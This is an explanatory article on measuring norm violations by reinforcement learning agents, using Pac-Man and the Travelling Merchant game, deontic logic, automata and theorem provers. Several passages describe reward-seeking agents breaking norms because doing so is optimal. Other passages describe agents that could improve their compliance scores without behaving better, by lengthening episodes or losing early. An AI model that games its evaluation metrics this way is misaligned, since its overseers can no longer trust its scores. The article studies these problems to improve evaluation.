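# Norm violations in reinforcement learning agents with and without norm-awareness

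## Norms, rewards and the question being tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total score. Norms are standards of acceptable behaviour. They can be ethical (help an injured person), social (leave the overtaking lane free unless you are passing) or legal (stop at a red light). Nothing in the training method ensures that the score reflects these norms. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) warned in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* that an agent whose only feedback measures task performance can violate societal norms or cause harm while doing its task optimally. For about a decade, researchers have tried to prevent this by giving agents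 explicit norms, mostly in small computer games where they can record every breach.

### A robot on a small grid

In a simple example, a delivery robot moves one cell at a time on a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts in the bottom left cell, and the customer's door is in the bottom right cell. The cell between them is lawn, and the top row is pavement. The robot can reach the door in two moves by going right twice across the lawn, or in four by going up, right, right and down. Reaching the door earns 10 points, and all other moves earn 0.

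Each cell is a state, each move is an action, and the points are the reward. Transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each cell after each move (the robot might slide on ice). The set of states, the actions available in each, the transition probabilities and the reward function together form a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

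The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. With γ = 0.9, the lawn route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the points arrive on the second move. The pavement route is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

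The robot knows none of this at the start. Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments with small games, has it keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After every move from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the robot corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

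The bracket contains the difference between the new estimate and the old one, with the maximum taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 and every entry starts at zero. On the robot's first trip across the lawn, the first move changes nothing, but the second move, into the door, raises the entry for "right, from the lawn" to 5. On the next trip, the first move raises the entry for "right, from the start" to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Over repeated trips, the reward affects the entries for earlier moves in this way. To learn about the other route, the robot must sometimes make a random move instead of the one with the highest entry. After enough trips, the entries for "right" and "up" at the start settle at 9 and 7.29, and the robot crosses the lawn every time.

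Norms refer to things such as lawns, but so far the lawn is only a cell with a position. Researchers therefore use a labelled Markov decision process, which tags each state with the facts true in it. The middle cell of the bottom row gets the label *lawn*. Labels change neither the rewards nor the moves, so a robot that ignores them learns exactly what it learned before. Many norms concern actions more than places, so Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, let their norms refer to the agent's action as well as to the labels. In a game, the labels are available without extra work. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that having labels is a strong assumption in other settings. They suggest that a separate technique such as object detection could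 supply them, but its mistakes would then also cause mistakes in judging who broke which norm.

### Writing norms down

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has a compact notation for norms. O(a|b) means that a is obligatory when b is true, so O(lock|night) is the duty to lock the door at night. F(a|b) means that a is forbidden when b is true, which amounts to an obligation to avoid a, O(¬a|b). A norm that applies in all circumstances has the condition ⊤, the statement that is always true, so "keep off the lawn" becomes F(lawn|⊤). An agent violates O(a|b) whenever b is true and a is false.

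P(a|b) permits a when b holds. Nobody can violate a permission, since a person allowed into a room may stay outside, but permissions affect what counts as a violation. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a TU Wien dissertation that underlies much of the later work, distinguishes weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, an explicitly stated exception. For example, if F(lawn|⊤) forbids crossing the lawn, adding P(lawn|emergency) lets a robot cross it to carry medicine to an emergency without violating the prohibition. An agent's norm base is the set of norms that an experimenter imposes on it in one experiment.

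Constitutive norms define things rather than direct behaviour, and have the form "in context c, x counts as y". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example that taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. Such definitions can determine whether a breach is detected. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes an agent that opens file X under a norm base that forbids violating patient privacy. The prohibition does not mention files, so the breach is detected only if the norm base also states that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. An experiment that omits this norm will record no violations, however often the agent opens the file.

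A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force only when the agent has broken another norm. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of drivers who must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles ahead and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to open more space in front. Neufeld distinguishes two kinds of contrary-to-duty obligation, which affect how breaches are counted. In some legal settings, obeying the later duty compensates for the earlier breach, so an agent may in theory break the first norm as often as it likes if it compensates each time. In other settings, the first breach still counts as a violation, and obeying the later duty only prevents a second one.

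Two further types of obligation involve deadlines. A maintenance obligation, once triggered, requires something to stay true until a deadline. For example, when the seat-belt sign lights up, passengers must keep their belts fastened until it goes off. An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once before a deadline, such as doing the shopping before the shop closes, as promised. The 2023 dissertation uses "maintenance obligation" for a duty with no deadline, such as wearing a helmet whenever you cycle, which the later papers call a punctual obligation. A passenger who unbuckles early is in breach at every moment until the sign goes off. A shopper who forgets commits one breach, at closing time, and no single action before then was wrong. Neither case can be judged from one state alone, because the judgment depends on remembering whether the duty has begun and whether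 the person has already met it.

### How a norm differs from a safety constraint

Engineers already have good tools for keeping learning agents safe, but safety constraints do not cover every norm. A typical safety constraint requires that some bad event never occur, such as the agent entering a dangerous cell. One tool, the shield, blocks actions that carry a high risk of violating such a constraint. A ban on hitting pedestrians is both a safety constraint and an ethical norm. But a car can avoid every collision and still drive so strangely or rudely that human drivers react in unsafe ways, as AIhub points out.

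The deeper difference is that norms describe ideal behaviour, from which actual behaviour may depart. Suppose the rule about the 10-metre gap is written as a constraint that the gap is always at least 10 metres. Once another car comes closer than that, the constraint is false for the whole journey, whether the driver then brakes or accelerates. A constraint of this form gives no guidance after its first failure, which is when a contrary-to-duty obligation begins to apply.

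One norm can also override another. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a dog, Fido, that one ought not to kill unless it is attacking a child, in which case one ought to kill it. Traffic law has the same structure. A driver must not proceed at a red light but in some places may turn right if it is safe. Neufeld notes that to apply this rule, an agent needs the prohibition, the conditional permission, a norm that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps another that moving within a metre of an object counts as unsafe.

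Sometimes every action available to an agent violates a norm. Neufeld imagines a self-driving car that follows a one-way street until it meets a private road, where it can only trespass or reverse illegally. This is a forced violation, which the agent can't avoid at that moment but could have avoided by choosing a better route earlier. A method that only blocks forbidden actions would leave the car with no action to take.

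Researchers disagree about whether these difficulties put norms beyond the reach of the safety tools, many of which use linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. In 2015 the logician Guido Governatori constructed a case, with permissions and a compensated breach, in which translating "obligatory" as "always true" gives wrong answers. A 2018 reply used the same logic to specify all the compliant behaviour in that case. Neufeld finds that the two papers address different questions. Although no formula of temporal logic behaves as an obligation does, one can often describe which sequences of states comply and which do not. That is enough to write a violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent breaks a given norm, and so to do much of the counting of violations.

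### Norm-blind and norm-aware agents

If the town forbids crossing the lawn, F(lawn|⊤), the robot's table does not change. "Right" is still worth 9 and "up" 7.29, so the robot breaks the norm once per delivery, and more training makes it do so more reliably. A larger reward for deliveries would not help, since it multiplies both values by the same factor. With γ = 1, where delay does not reduce the reward, the two routes tie and whether the robot complies is a matter of chance. If the lawn lay on the longer route, the robot would always comply without knowing about the norm. How often such an agent breaks a norm therefore depends on whether the forbidden act happens to lie on the most rewarding route.

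In the Travelling Merchant, a game in which the agent gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market, bandits attack in certain cells. Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant on the game's rewards alone for 3,000 episodes, well after its learning had levelled off. It learned to take the route with the most resources, which runs through the dangerous cells, and to fight the bandits when attacked. This behaviour is optimal for the game's rewards, but it repeatedly violates a "pacifist" norm base, which forbids entering those cells and obliges a merchant under attack to negotiate.

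A merchant or robot of this kind is norm-blind, meaning it learns from the task reward alone and has no access to the norms. Alcaraz compares such an agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket as his conscience. An agent is norm-aware if it uses an explicit representation of the norms when learning or choosing actions. It may use that representation to rule out actions as they come up, add a second objective to training, or penalize breaches.

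An engineer could also deduct 5 points whenever the robot steps on the lawn cell. The robot would then keep to the pavement, but it would be easy to misclassify because it falls between the two categories. It is not norm-blind, since its reward covers more than the task, and it is not norm-aware, since only a number represents the norm. This hardly matters for one lawn, but Neufeld objects that nobody can list by hand every combination of state and action that violates a full traffic code, and that when the agent misbehaves, there is only a table of numbers to inspect.

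The question is whether explicit norm information lowers the violation count relative to a norm-blind agent, by how much, and how much worse the agent does at its task as a result. On the grid, a norm-aware robot that takes the pavement reduces violations from one per delivery to zero, but it makes two extra moves and its return falls from 9 to 7.29, or 19 per cent. Real comparisons are seldom this simple. On the map Neufeld uses for the pacifist merchant, zero violations is the wrong target because the first dangerous area is unavoidable. Even a perfect agent must enter it, hand over its goods and then avoid the second area.

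An agent can also know a norm and still break it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark mainly for agents built on language models, includes a condition in which the model is told the norm outright, to separate failure to learn a norm from failure to follow one. It credits an agent with full success only if the agent completes the whole task without a single violation. The score has to include the task because the robot could avoid every violation by never leaving its starting cell, without delivering the parcel.

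## Choosing the task, the norms and the norm-blind baseline

Researchers have to choose the task and the norms together. If the delivery robot's quickest route had not crossed the lawn, comparing it with a norm-aware robot would have shown no difference. Much of the evidence in this field comes from two small environments, a version of Pac-Man and the Travelling Merchant.

### What makes a test informative

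First, obeying the norm must cost the agent something. An experimenter can often work out the cost in advance by comparing the best return with and without the norm. Neufeld and colleagues describe a small merchant map on which extracting a resource earns 50 points and delivering it to the market earns another 100. From one cell on this map, the merchant can extract ore at step 2, extract wood at step 4 and unload at the market at step 10. With γ = 0.9, taking only the ore is worth

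50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ ≈ 75

and taking the wood as well is worth

50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ ≈ 143.

A ban on taking wood therefore removes nearly half the return, and a norm-blind merchant that has learned the game well will break it.

An experimenter can also change the task while keeping the world much the same. Alcaraz uses a grid on which a taxi earns 100 points for bringing a passenger to a building. One variant removes the time penalty for driving without a passenger. Another uses a new grid, meant to reveal differences in the agents' behaviour.

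The agent must also be able to comply most of the time without giving up the task. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tried a norm base so broad that it kept Pac-Man out of regions of the maze, including some with food it needed to win. The agent ate no ghosts and lost every game. A few forced violations are useful, though, because they trigger contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after a norm is broken.

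Finally, the agent, or whatever module judges it, must be able to observe the facts that the norm refers to. In the first version of the merchant game in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the labels covered places and possessions but not actions. To forbid cutting wood, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni had to describe it by its effect, as standing at a tree in one state and at loose wood in the next. That description also fits a merchant who walks from a tree into a neighbouring cell where wood already lies, so the rule could forbid a harmless step.

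### Vegan Pac-Man

In the arcade game, Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while ghosts roam. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues added a rule against eating ghosts, and Neufeld and colleagues later reused their maze. The maze measures 20 by 11 cells and holds 97 food pellets, two power pellets, and a blue and an orange ghost that move at random. On each turn, the agent chooses North, South, East, West or Stop, but it can't choose a direction blocked by a wall.

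Pac-Man gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per time step. Touching a ghost normally ends the game and loses 500 points, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, both ghosts become "scared" for a time and it can eat each of them for 200 points. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. The 800-point difference comes from four ghosts, two for each power pellet, so the norm against eating ghosts lowers the maximum score by 37 per cent.

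The vegan norm base contains one prohibition, F(eat ghost|⊤). The vegetarian norm base's prohibition applies only to the blue ghost. To apply either, a program needs the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the actions available. Neufeld and colleagues added constitutive norms that define eating a ghost in terms of these facts. Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one step of the cell to the north. The definition is deliberately cautious because Pac-Man cannot predict where the ghost will go, so any move that might end in eating the ghost counts as forbidden.

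Under this definition, Neufeld and colleagues proved exactly when the vegan norm forces a violation. If Pac-Man has three or more directions open, two ghosts cannot block them all. A forced violation can therefore happen only in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at its entrance. Nearly all the violations they recorded happened in corridors or corners, and a dead end trapped Pac-Man only once in two thousand games. Under the vegetarian norm base, only a dead end can force a violation, since one protected ghost cannot block two directions.

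The game also has a quirk that tests observability. If Pac-Man and the blue ghost step onto a power pellet at the same moment, the software makes the ghost scared after Pac-Man has moved but before it determines who eats whom. Pac-Man therefore eats the ghost, even though the ghost was not edible when Pac-Man chose its move and no norm in the norm base forbade that move.

Vegan Pac-Man tests a simple prohibition in an environment with a lot of randomness. Vegetarian Pac-Man also tests whether the agent can tell a forbidden act from a permitted one that looks almost the same. An agent that flees from every ghost would never violate the vegetarian norm but would give up as much as 400 points from orange ghosts. Experimenters should therefore report how many orange ghosts the agent eats as well as how many blue ones.

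Researchers have added harder norms to the same game. In one variant, if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. In another, from a 2026 study with deep neural networks, Neufeld and colleagues oblige Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which directly conflicts with the vegan norm. These additions are somewhat artificial. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, who first put a normative supervisor into the game in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, concede that the game offers few opportunities to use meaningful ethical norms.

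### The Travelling Merchant

The merchant game offers more variety. The agent, a merchant, starts at home and crosses a forest, divided into cells, to a market on the other side. It can move in four directions but cannot step back into the cell it just left. It uses the action *extract* to get wood from trees and ore from rocks. In the first version, it then had to pick up the material with a separate action. The merchant earns points for gathering resources and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else.

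Some cells are dangerous, and bandits attack the merchant there. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means unloading and losing all its goods. It can also try to escape, but for simplicity the researchers set escape to fail every time.

In the 2024 version, labels record the type of cell, whether bandits are attacking, what the merchant carries and whether the sun is down. The first version had no sunset label, so nobody could have tested a sunset deadline in it. The main norm bases differ in the kind of reasoning they require:

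| Norm base | What it requires | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | Stay out of dangerous cells; if attacked there, unload | A duty that follows a breach |
| Environmentally friendly | Do not extract wood, except when carrying none | An exception to a prohibition |
| Early | After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | A deadline |
| Early, with a danger ban | Reach the market before sunset; as a lower priority, avoid dangerous cells | A conflict between norms |

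The wood rule is easy to check by counting the wood a merchant arrives with. A merchant that obeys the rule and still plays well arrives with exactly one piece. Two pieces would mean it broke the rule, and none would mean it ignored the exception and missed a permitted gain.

The danger ban needs more care, because the merchant cannot reach the market without entering at least one dangerous cell. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, reports that under the danger ban alone the merchant circles near its home until time runs out (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning). For the pacifist tests, the researchers changed the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, which forced it to violate the ban when it first entered danger. In the test of conflicting norms, the sunset deadline has priority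 and gives the merchant a reason to leave.

The two games suit different purposes. The merchant's journey involves no chance when escape is certain to fail, so an observer can see from a single route which norms the agent followed and where. But the violation count is coarse, because each trip offers only a few opportunities to break any rule. Pac-Man's ghosts move differently in every game, so researchers can estimate how often violations occur over a thousand games. However, the basic Pac-Man norm is too simple to reveal much about how an agent handles exceptions or deadlines.

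### Three norm-blind Pac-Man agents

An agent can be norm-blind in more than one way, and the choice of baseline can make the same norm-aware agent look excellent or poor. In the 2022 study, Neufeld and colleagues ran three Pac-Man agents that were not given the vegan norm. One moved at random. The other two, which they called "safe" and "hungry", learned by Q-learning over 250 training games. They tested each of the three agents on 1,000 games.

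| Policy | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Total | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0% | −445 |
| Safe | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.067 | 90.5% | 1,208 |
| Hungry | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 90.9% | 1,608 |

The random agent has the fewest violations because it plays very badly. Its average score is only 55 points above the 500-point penalty for being caught, so it evidently dies early, usually without eating a ghost. The hungry agent, as expected from the argument so far, learns that scared ghosts are worth 200 points and eats 1.74 of a possible four per game.

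The safe agent wins almost as many games as the hungry one but eats about 26 times fewer ghosts, even though it has no norm against eating them. Its training algorithm does not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so the agent learns to treat both the same way. Roughly, if a share p of all collisions involved scared ghosts, a collision would be worth 200p − 500(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 5/7. Because ghosts are dangerous for much of the game and the agent cannot tell when eating one would earn points, it learns to avoid them all, and so complies with a norm it does not have.

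The norm-blind agent must therefore be able to observe whatever makes the forbidden act rewarding. If it can't, the reward and the norm don't conflict in what it observes, even though they conflict in the game. The safe agent is still a useful control for testing whether a supervisor spoils good play, but it is a poor baseline for measuring how much a norm-aware agent improves on reward-seeking behaviour.

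The choice of baseline greatly changes the headline result. When Neufeld and colleagues added a supervisor that removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses, the hungry agent ate 0.043 ghosts per game. This is 97.5 per cent fewer than the same agent ate without the supervisor, 36 per cent fewer than the safe agent ate, and three times as many as the random agent ate. Only the first comparison shows the effect of the supervisor, because the other two also change the agent.

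The baseline figures vary between studies. In their earlier tests of 100 games, Neufeld and colleagues recorded 0.05 ghosts eaten per game for the safe agent and 1.70 for the hungry one. The hungry agent's average score was 1,503.5 in those tests, compared with 1,607.6 in the later study and 1,675.9 for the baseline that Noothigattu and colleagues trained on the same maze. In the later study, the safe agent ate 60 orange ghosts but only 7 blue ones, which is odd because both move at random. Its total of 0.067 ghosts per game is best treated as approximate. The hungry agent's count is more reliable because it hardly changed between the two studies.

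### A ladder of baselines

Even a competent norm-blind agent may differ from a norm-aware one in several ways at once. The norm-aware agent may receive extra inputs, a changed reward and the verdicts of a logical theorem prover. If it commits fewer violations, a single comparison cannot show which of these was responsible. A sequence of agents, each with one more ingredient than the last, can separate them:

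| Agent | What it adds | What the addition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Nothing | The starting level of violations |
| Task reward with memory inputs | The inputs that norm-aware agents use to keep track of duties | The effect of extra information |
| Hand-written penalty | A deduction for breaches that the programmer lists | The effect of discouraging breaches |
| Full norm-awareness | An explicit norm base that determines what counts as a breach | The effect of representing the norms |

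Memory inputs matter for duties that extend over time. To judge a sunset deadline, a program must track whether the merchant has left home and reached the market. Several methods track each norm with a small state machine, called an automaton, and add its current state to the agent's observations. A norm-blind agent with the same inputs but no penalties would show whether this information changes behaviour by itself. The extra inputs might slow learning, since two automata with three states each would expand a table of 100 states to as many as 900. They might also increase violations. Neither the safe agent nor the hungry agent has a norm, but the hungry agent, which can recognise scared ghosts, eats 1.74 ghosts per game, compared with 0.067 for the safe agent.

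The agent with a hand-written penalty needs one large enough to change its best policy. On the small merchant map, a deduction for taking wood does this only if it exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103 points. With a deduction of 50, the merchant would keep taking wood, and the comparison would overstate the norm-aware agent's advantage. For a fair comparison, the penalty agent needs as much tuning as the norm-aware agent.

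For a simple norm, moving from a hand-written penalty to full norm-awareness may make no difference. The vegan norm, F(eat ghost|⊤), forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, and the agent loses the same points for eating one whether a programmer wrote the penalty or a program derived it from the norm. Representing norms explicitly should help only where breaches are hard to list by hand, as with exceptions, deadlines and duties that follow a breach. A study that tests only the vegan norm can therefore show that penalties or filters work, but not that explicit norms work better than a well-chosen penalty.

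Full norm-awareness takes several forms. The supervisor filters actions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) introduces *norm-guided* learning, which leaves the task reward unchanged and adds a second reward function that penalizes the agent whenever it violates the norm base. Normative restraining bolts attach a penalty to each violation specification. This last method is closer to a hand-written penalty than it looks. The norm base determined when to penalize the agent, but Neufeld and colleagues chose the size of the penalties by trial and error in 2024. For the pacifist merchant, they settled on 5 points for entering danger and 120 for failing to unload under attack.

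Published studies mostly compare the two ends of this range. The 2022 Pac-Man study compares agents that have only a task reward to agents with a supervisor. The 2024 merchant study compares a norm-free route to routes learned with restraining bolts. Neither includes a norm-blind agent with memory inputs or one with a hand-written penalty. In the 2026 study, the norm-aware agents receive the automaton states as inputs, but it is unclear whether the unguided baseline does too.

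The missing intermediate baselines matter less for the supervisor than for the other methods. The supervisor was originally designed to work on an agent that has already finished training, so the same policy can play with and without it, and any change in behaviour comes from the supervisor. This separation may be less complete in the 2022 experiments. Neufeld and colleagues attribute a higher violation rate in one variant to the rewards the learner collected from ghosts it was permitted to eat, which implies that some learning took place under supervision. Methods that change the reward during training do not allow a comparison on a single policy, so only the intermediate baselines can separate the effects of their components.

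### Training budgets and repeated runs

Agents trained for different lengths of time may violate norms at different rates for that reason alone. After 100 training games, a vegetarian Pac-Man under the supervisor ate one blue ghost in 100 test games. After 250 training games with the same norms, it ate none in 1,000. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra training, since a better player has no reason to enter the dead end, which contains no food.

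Longer training can also increase a norm-blind agent's number of violations, as it did for the robot on the lawn. Comparing a long-trained baseline with a norm-aware agent that trained briefly can therefore exaggerate the benefit of norm-awareness. In the 2026 study, the unguided agents trained for 20 million steps and some of the norm-aware ones for as few as 2.5 million. The imbalance was reversed in the 2024 merchant experiments, where agents trained for 3,000 episodes without norms and 5,000 with them.

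Giving every agent the same training budget can also be unfair, because an agent with extra inputs and goals has more to learn. The alternative is to train each agent until it stops improving, as Neufeld and colleagues did with the norm-free merchant. The strongest design would give every agent the same budget and make it long enough for the slowest learner to stop improving.

Q-learning involves random exploration, so two agents with identical settings can learn different policies. A thousand test games measure one trained policy precisely, but they do not show whether another training run would produce a similar one. The 2026 study therefore trained 20 policies for each result and tested each over 10,000 games. For the merchant, more test games would add nothing, because a fixed policy in a world without chance follows the same route every time. Only new training runs can show whether the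 merchant's good behaviour was typical of the method. The statistical tests needed for a comparison should treat each training run, not each game, as one observation.

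## Defining and counting violations

Comparing a norm-blind agent with a norm-aware one requires a procedure that converts a record of behaviour into a number. Researchers use two procedures. One translates each norm into a temporal formula and checks it against the history of an episode, and the other gives a theorem prover one state and one action at a time. The two detect different breaches. Even when their findings match, the same short journey can count as 1, 3 or 4 violations, or as a cost of 135, depending on the unit chosen.

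### From a norm to a formula

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. □p is true of a history if p is true at every step, and ◇p if p is true at some step. The formula p U q, read "p until q", is true if q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before it. Neufeld and colleagues start from a description of the histories that comply with a norm, and negate it. An agent complies with O(a|b) if a is true whenever b is, which is □(b → a). The violation specification is therefore

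◇(b ∧ ¬a)

or "at some step, b is true and a is false". For the ban on crossing the lawn, it reduces to ◇lawn.

An agent scored on compliance instead of violations would earn credit at every step where the norm did not apply, because □(b → a) also holds as long as b is false. The agent could then improve its score by making the episode longer.

Duties with deadlines need three ingredients: a trigger b, a requirement a and a deadline d. An agent violates a maintenance obligation if the duty begins and a then fails before the deadline has passed:

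◇(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a))

It violates an achievement obligation if the duty begins and the deadline arrives with a still not done:

◇(b ∧ (¬a U d))

For the merchant that must reach the market before sunset, the second formula becomes ◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)).

These formulas settle details that the English wording leaves open. A merchant that reaches the market at the same step as sunset is late, because "until" covers only the steps before sunset. A violation also requires the deadline to arrive, so if the episode ends before sunset, the merchant has not violated the norm, however far it is from the market. Similarly, a Pac-Man that must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100 has a count of zero if a ghost catches it at 60 points. A poor player can therefore keep its count down by losing early, so experimenters should also report how many episodes reached the deadline.

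### Automata and resetting

A formula is true or false of a whole history, so by itself it can show at most one violation per episode. To find individual violations, researchers translate the formula into an automaton that reads the labels and the agent's action at each step.

| Norm | Ordinary states | What leads to the state "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional obligation | Watching | b is true and a is false |
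| Maintenance obligation | No duty; duty in force | a is false while the duty is in force |
| Achievement obligation | No duty; duty pending | The deadline arrives while the duty is pending |

A maintenance automaton returns to "no duty" when the deadline arrives, and an achievement automaton does so when the agent has done what the norm requires.

Once the automaton enters the trap state "violated", it never leaves, because it remains true that a violation happened. Suppose a seat-belt sign lights up at step 1 and goes off at step 10, and a passenger sits unbuckled at steps 3, 4 and 5. The sensible count is three violations, one for each unbuckled step. Counting the steps that the automaton spends in "violated" gives eight by step 10, and the number keeps rising although the passenger has buckled up again. Counting only arrivals in that state gives one.

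Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation. For conditional and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state before the violation, because the duty is still in force. If the passenger's automaton returned to its initial state instead, it would go back to "no duty" after step 3 and miss the violations at steps 4 and 5. Resetting also affects what agents learn. Neufeld and colleagues note that without it, the pacifist merchant would not have avoided the second dangerous area, since after its first violation it would have been penalized either way.

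The rule for maintenance obligations can undercount violations. If the trigger is the moment the sign lights up and the passenger is unbuckled then, the automaton moves directly from "no duty" to "violated" and then back to "no duty". It records only one violation even if the passenger never buckles up. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing a trigger that lasts, such as the sign being lit.

### One journey in several units

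Suppose a merchant under the pacifist norm base spends three consecutive steps in dangerous cells. Bandits attack at one of those steps, and the merchant fights when it should have unloaded its goods. The penalties are again 5 points for each step in danger and 120 for failing to unload under attack.

| Unit | Merchant fights | Merchant surrenders |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with any violation | 1 | 1 |
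| Entries into danger | 1 | 1 |
| Steps with at least one violation | 3 | 3 |
| Violations, counted at each step | 4 | 3 |
| Penalty-weighted cost | 3 × 5 + 120 = 135 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

Only the last two rows reflect that the merchant obeyed its contrary-to-duty obligation when it surrendered. A study that reported only bad episodes or entries would find no difference between the two merchants.

Coarser units suit some norms. Counting the episodes that contain a violation works for a deadline that comes once per episode, or for a norm so important that a single breach makes the whole episode a failure. Counting events works for norms where duration hardly matters, though the experimenter must then decide when one event ends and the next begins. A merchant that steps out of danger for one move and then back in has entered twice, even though it may have spent less time in danger than a merchant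 that entered once.

Dividing the violations by the number of steps gives a rate, which helps when episodes differ in length. But an agent can lower its rate by taking extra steps without violations. Four violations in a 20-step trip make 0.2 per step, and if the merchant first circles near its home for another 20 steps, the rate falls to 0.1 with no improvement in its conduct. Violations per episode, on the other hand, can be low just because the episode is short. The random Pac-Man, for example, died before it had much chance to eat anything.

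A share of possible violations puts different norms on a common scale. In the 2026 Pac-Man study, the most ghosts Pac-Man can eat is four per game, and one unguided agent ate 3.71, or 93 per cent of the maximum. Neufeld and colleagues also use a normalised count,

(maximum − actual) / maximum

which is 1 for an agent with no violations and falls towards 0 as they increase. The unguided agent scores about 0.07.

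The denominator is the weak point of any violation share, and for contrary-to-duty obligations it is better to use the number of occasions on which the duty applied than the maximum possible number. One such obligation in that study requires Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. Among the agents trained with proximal policy optimization, those that learned this norm best broke it 0.0032 times per game, which Neufeld and colleagues report as 0.08 per cent of all possible times. That figure assumes four ghosts per game, but these agents ate only about 1.1, so they broke the norm on 0.29 per cent of the occasions when it applied. Both shares are tiny, but the difference could matter in other cases. An agent that ate one ghost per game and never stood still afterwards would have a violation share of 25 per cent by the maximum and 100 per cent by the occasions on which the duty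 applied.

Weighting violations by their penalties can reverse a ranking based on counts. A merchant that spends ten steps in danger and surrenders whenever bandits attack has ten violations and a cost of 50. One that spends a single step in danger and fights has two violations and a cost of 125. Which of them behaved better depends on how bad fighting is compared with being in danger. The penalties don't measure moral seriousness, because Neufeld and colleagues chose them by trial and error to produce the right behaviour. It is safer to report a separate count for each norm, with the weighted cost beside it. This is easy in a later version of their method, which treats each norm as a distinct objective.

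### Violations that no single norm reveals

The automata described so far check each norm separately. Neufeld argued in 2024 that a system of norms can be violated even when no norm in it appears violated on its own, as in the patient-file example. Alcaraz gives the example of a rule that all fences must be white. If a constitutive norm defines a red fence as not white, the labels "fence" and "red fence" together amount to a violation.

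Neufeld's earlier supervisor handled such cases badly because it checked only for actions the theorem prover could prove were forbidden. This works for prohibitions. For example, if jaywalking counts as breaking traffic law, a programmer can add a rule that forbids jaywalking whenever breaking traffic law is forbidden.

The programmer's trick fails for obligations that an agent can meet in more than one way. Suppose a merchant under attack must negotiate, and unloading and singing both count as negotiating. The trick makes both actions obligatory. Since the merchant can perform only one action at a time, each obligation rules out the other action, and the prover finds a conflict even though either action would meet the original obligation.

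Neufeld therefore changed the definition. An agent commits a violation when the prover can derive that p is obligatory but cannot derive p. The algorithm applies this test to one state and one action, in five steps:

1. List the facts, which are the labels true in the state, the negations of all the other labels, and the action the agent takes.
2. Add the obligations, permissions and constitutive norms, together with any priorities between conflicting norms.
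3. Run the theorem prover, a program called SPINdle, once to obtain every conclusion that follows.
4. Go through the statements in the theory, and add 1 to the count for each statement p such that "p is obligatory" is among the conclusions and p is not.
5. Return the count.

When bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous cell, the prover derives two obligations, to be out of danger and to negotiate. If the merchant fights, neither "not in danger" nor "negotiate" follows from the facts, so the step counts as two violations. If it unloads or sings, "negotiate" follows, so the step counts as one. The other two steps in danger, where nobody attacks, add one violation each. The total for a journey in which the merchant fights is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table.

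The algorithm counts unmet requirements rather than broken norms, so if a law and a promise both oblige the merchant to unload, ignoring them produces one violation. It weighs all violations equally, although Neufeld suggests weights as a possible extension. It also records a violation whenever it cannot prove that a requirement was met, so missing labels can create violations. If the labelling software records a white fence only as "fence", the fence would break the rule about white fences because nothing establishes that it is white.

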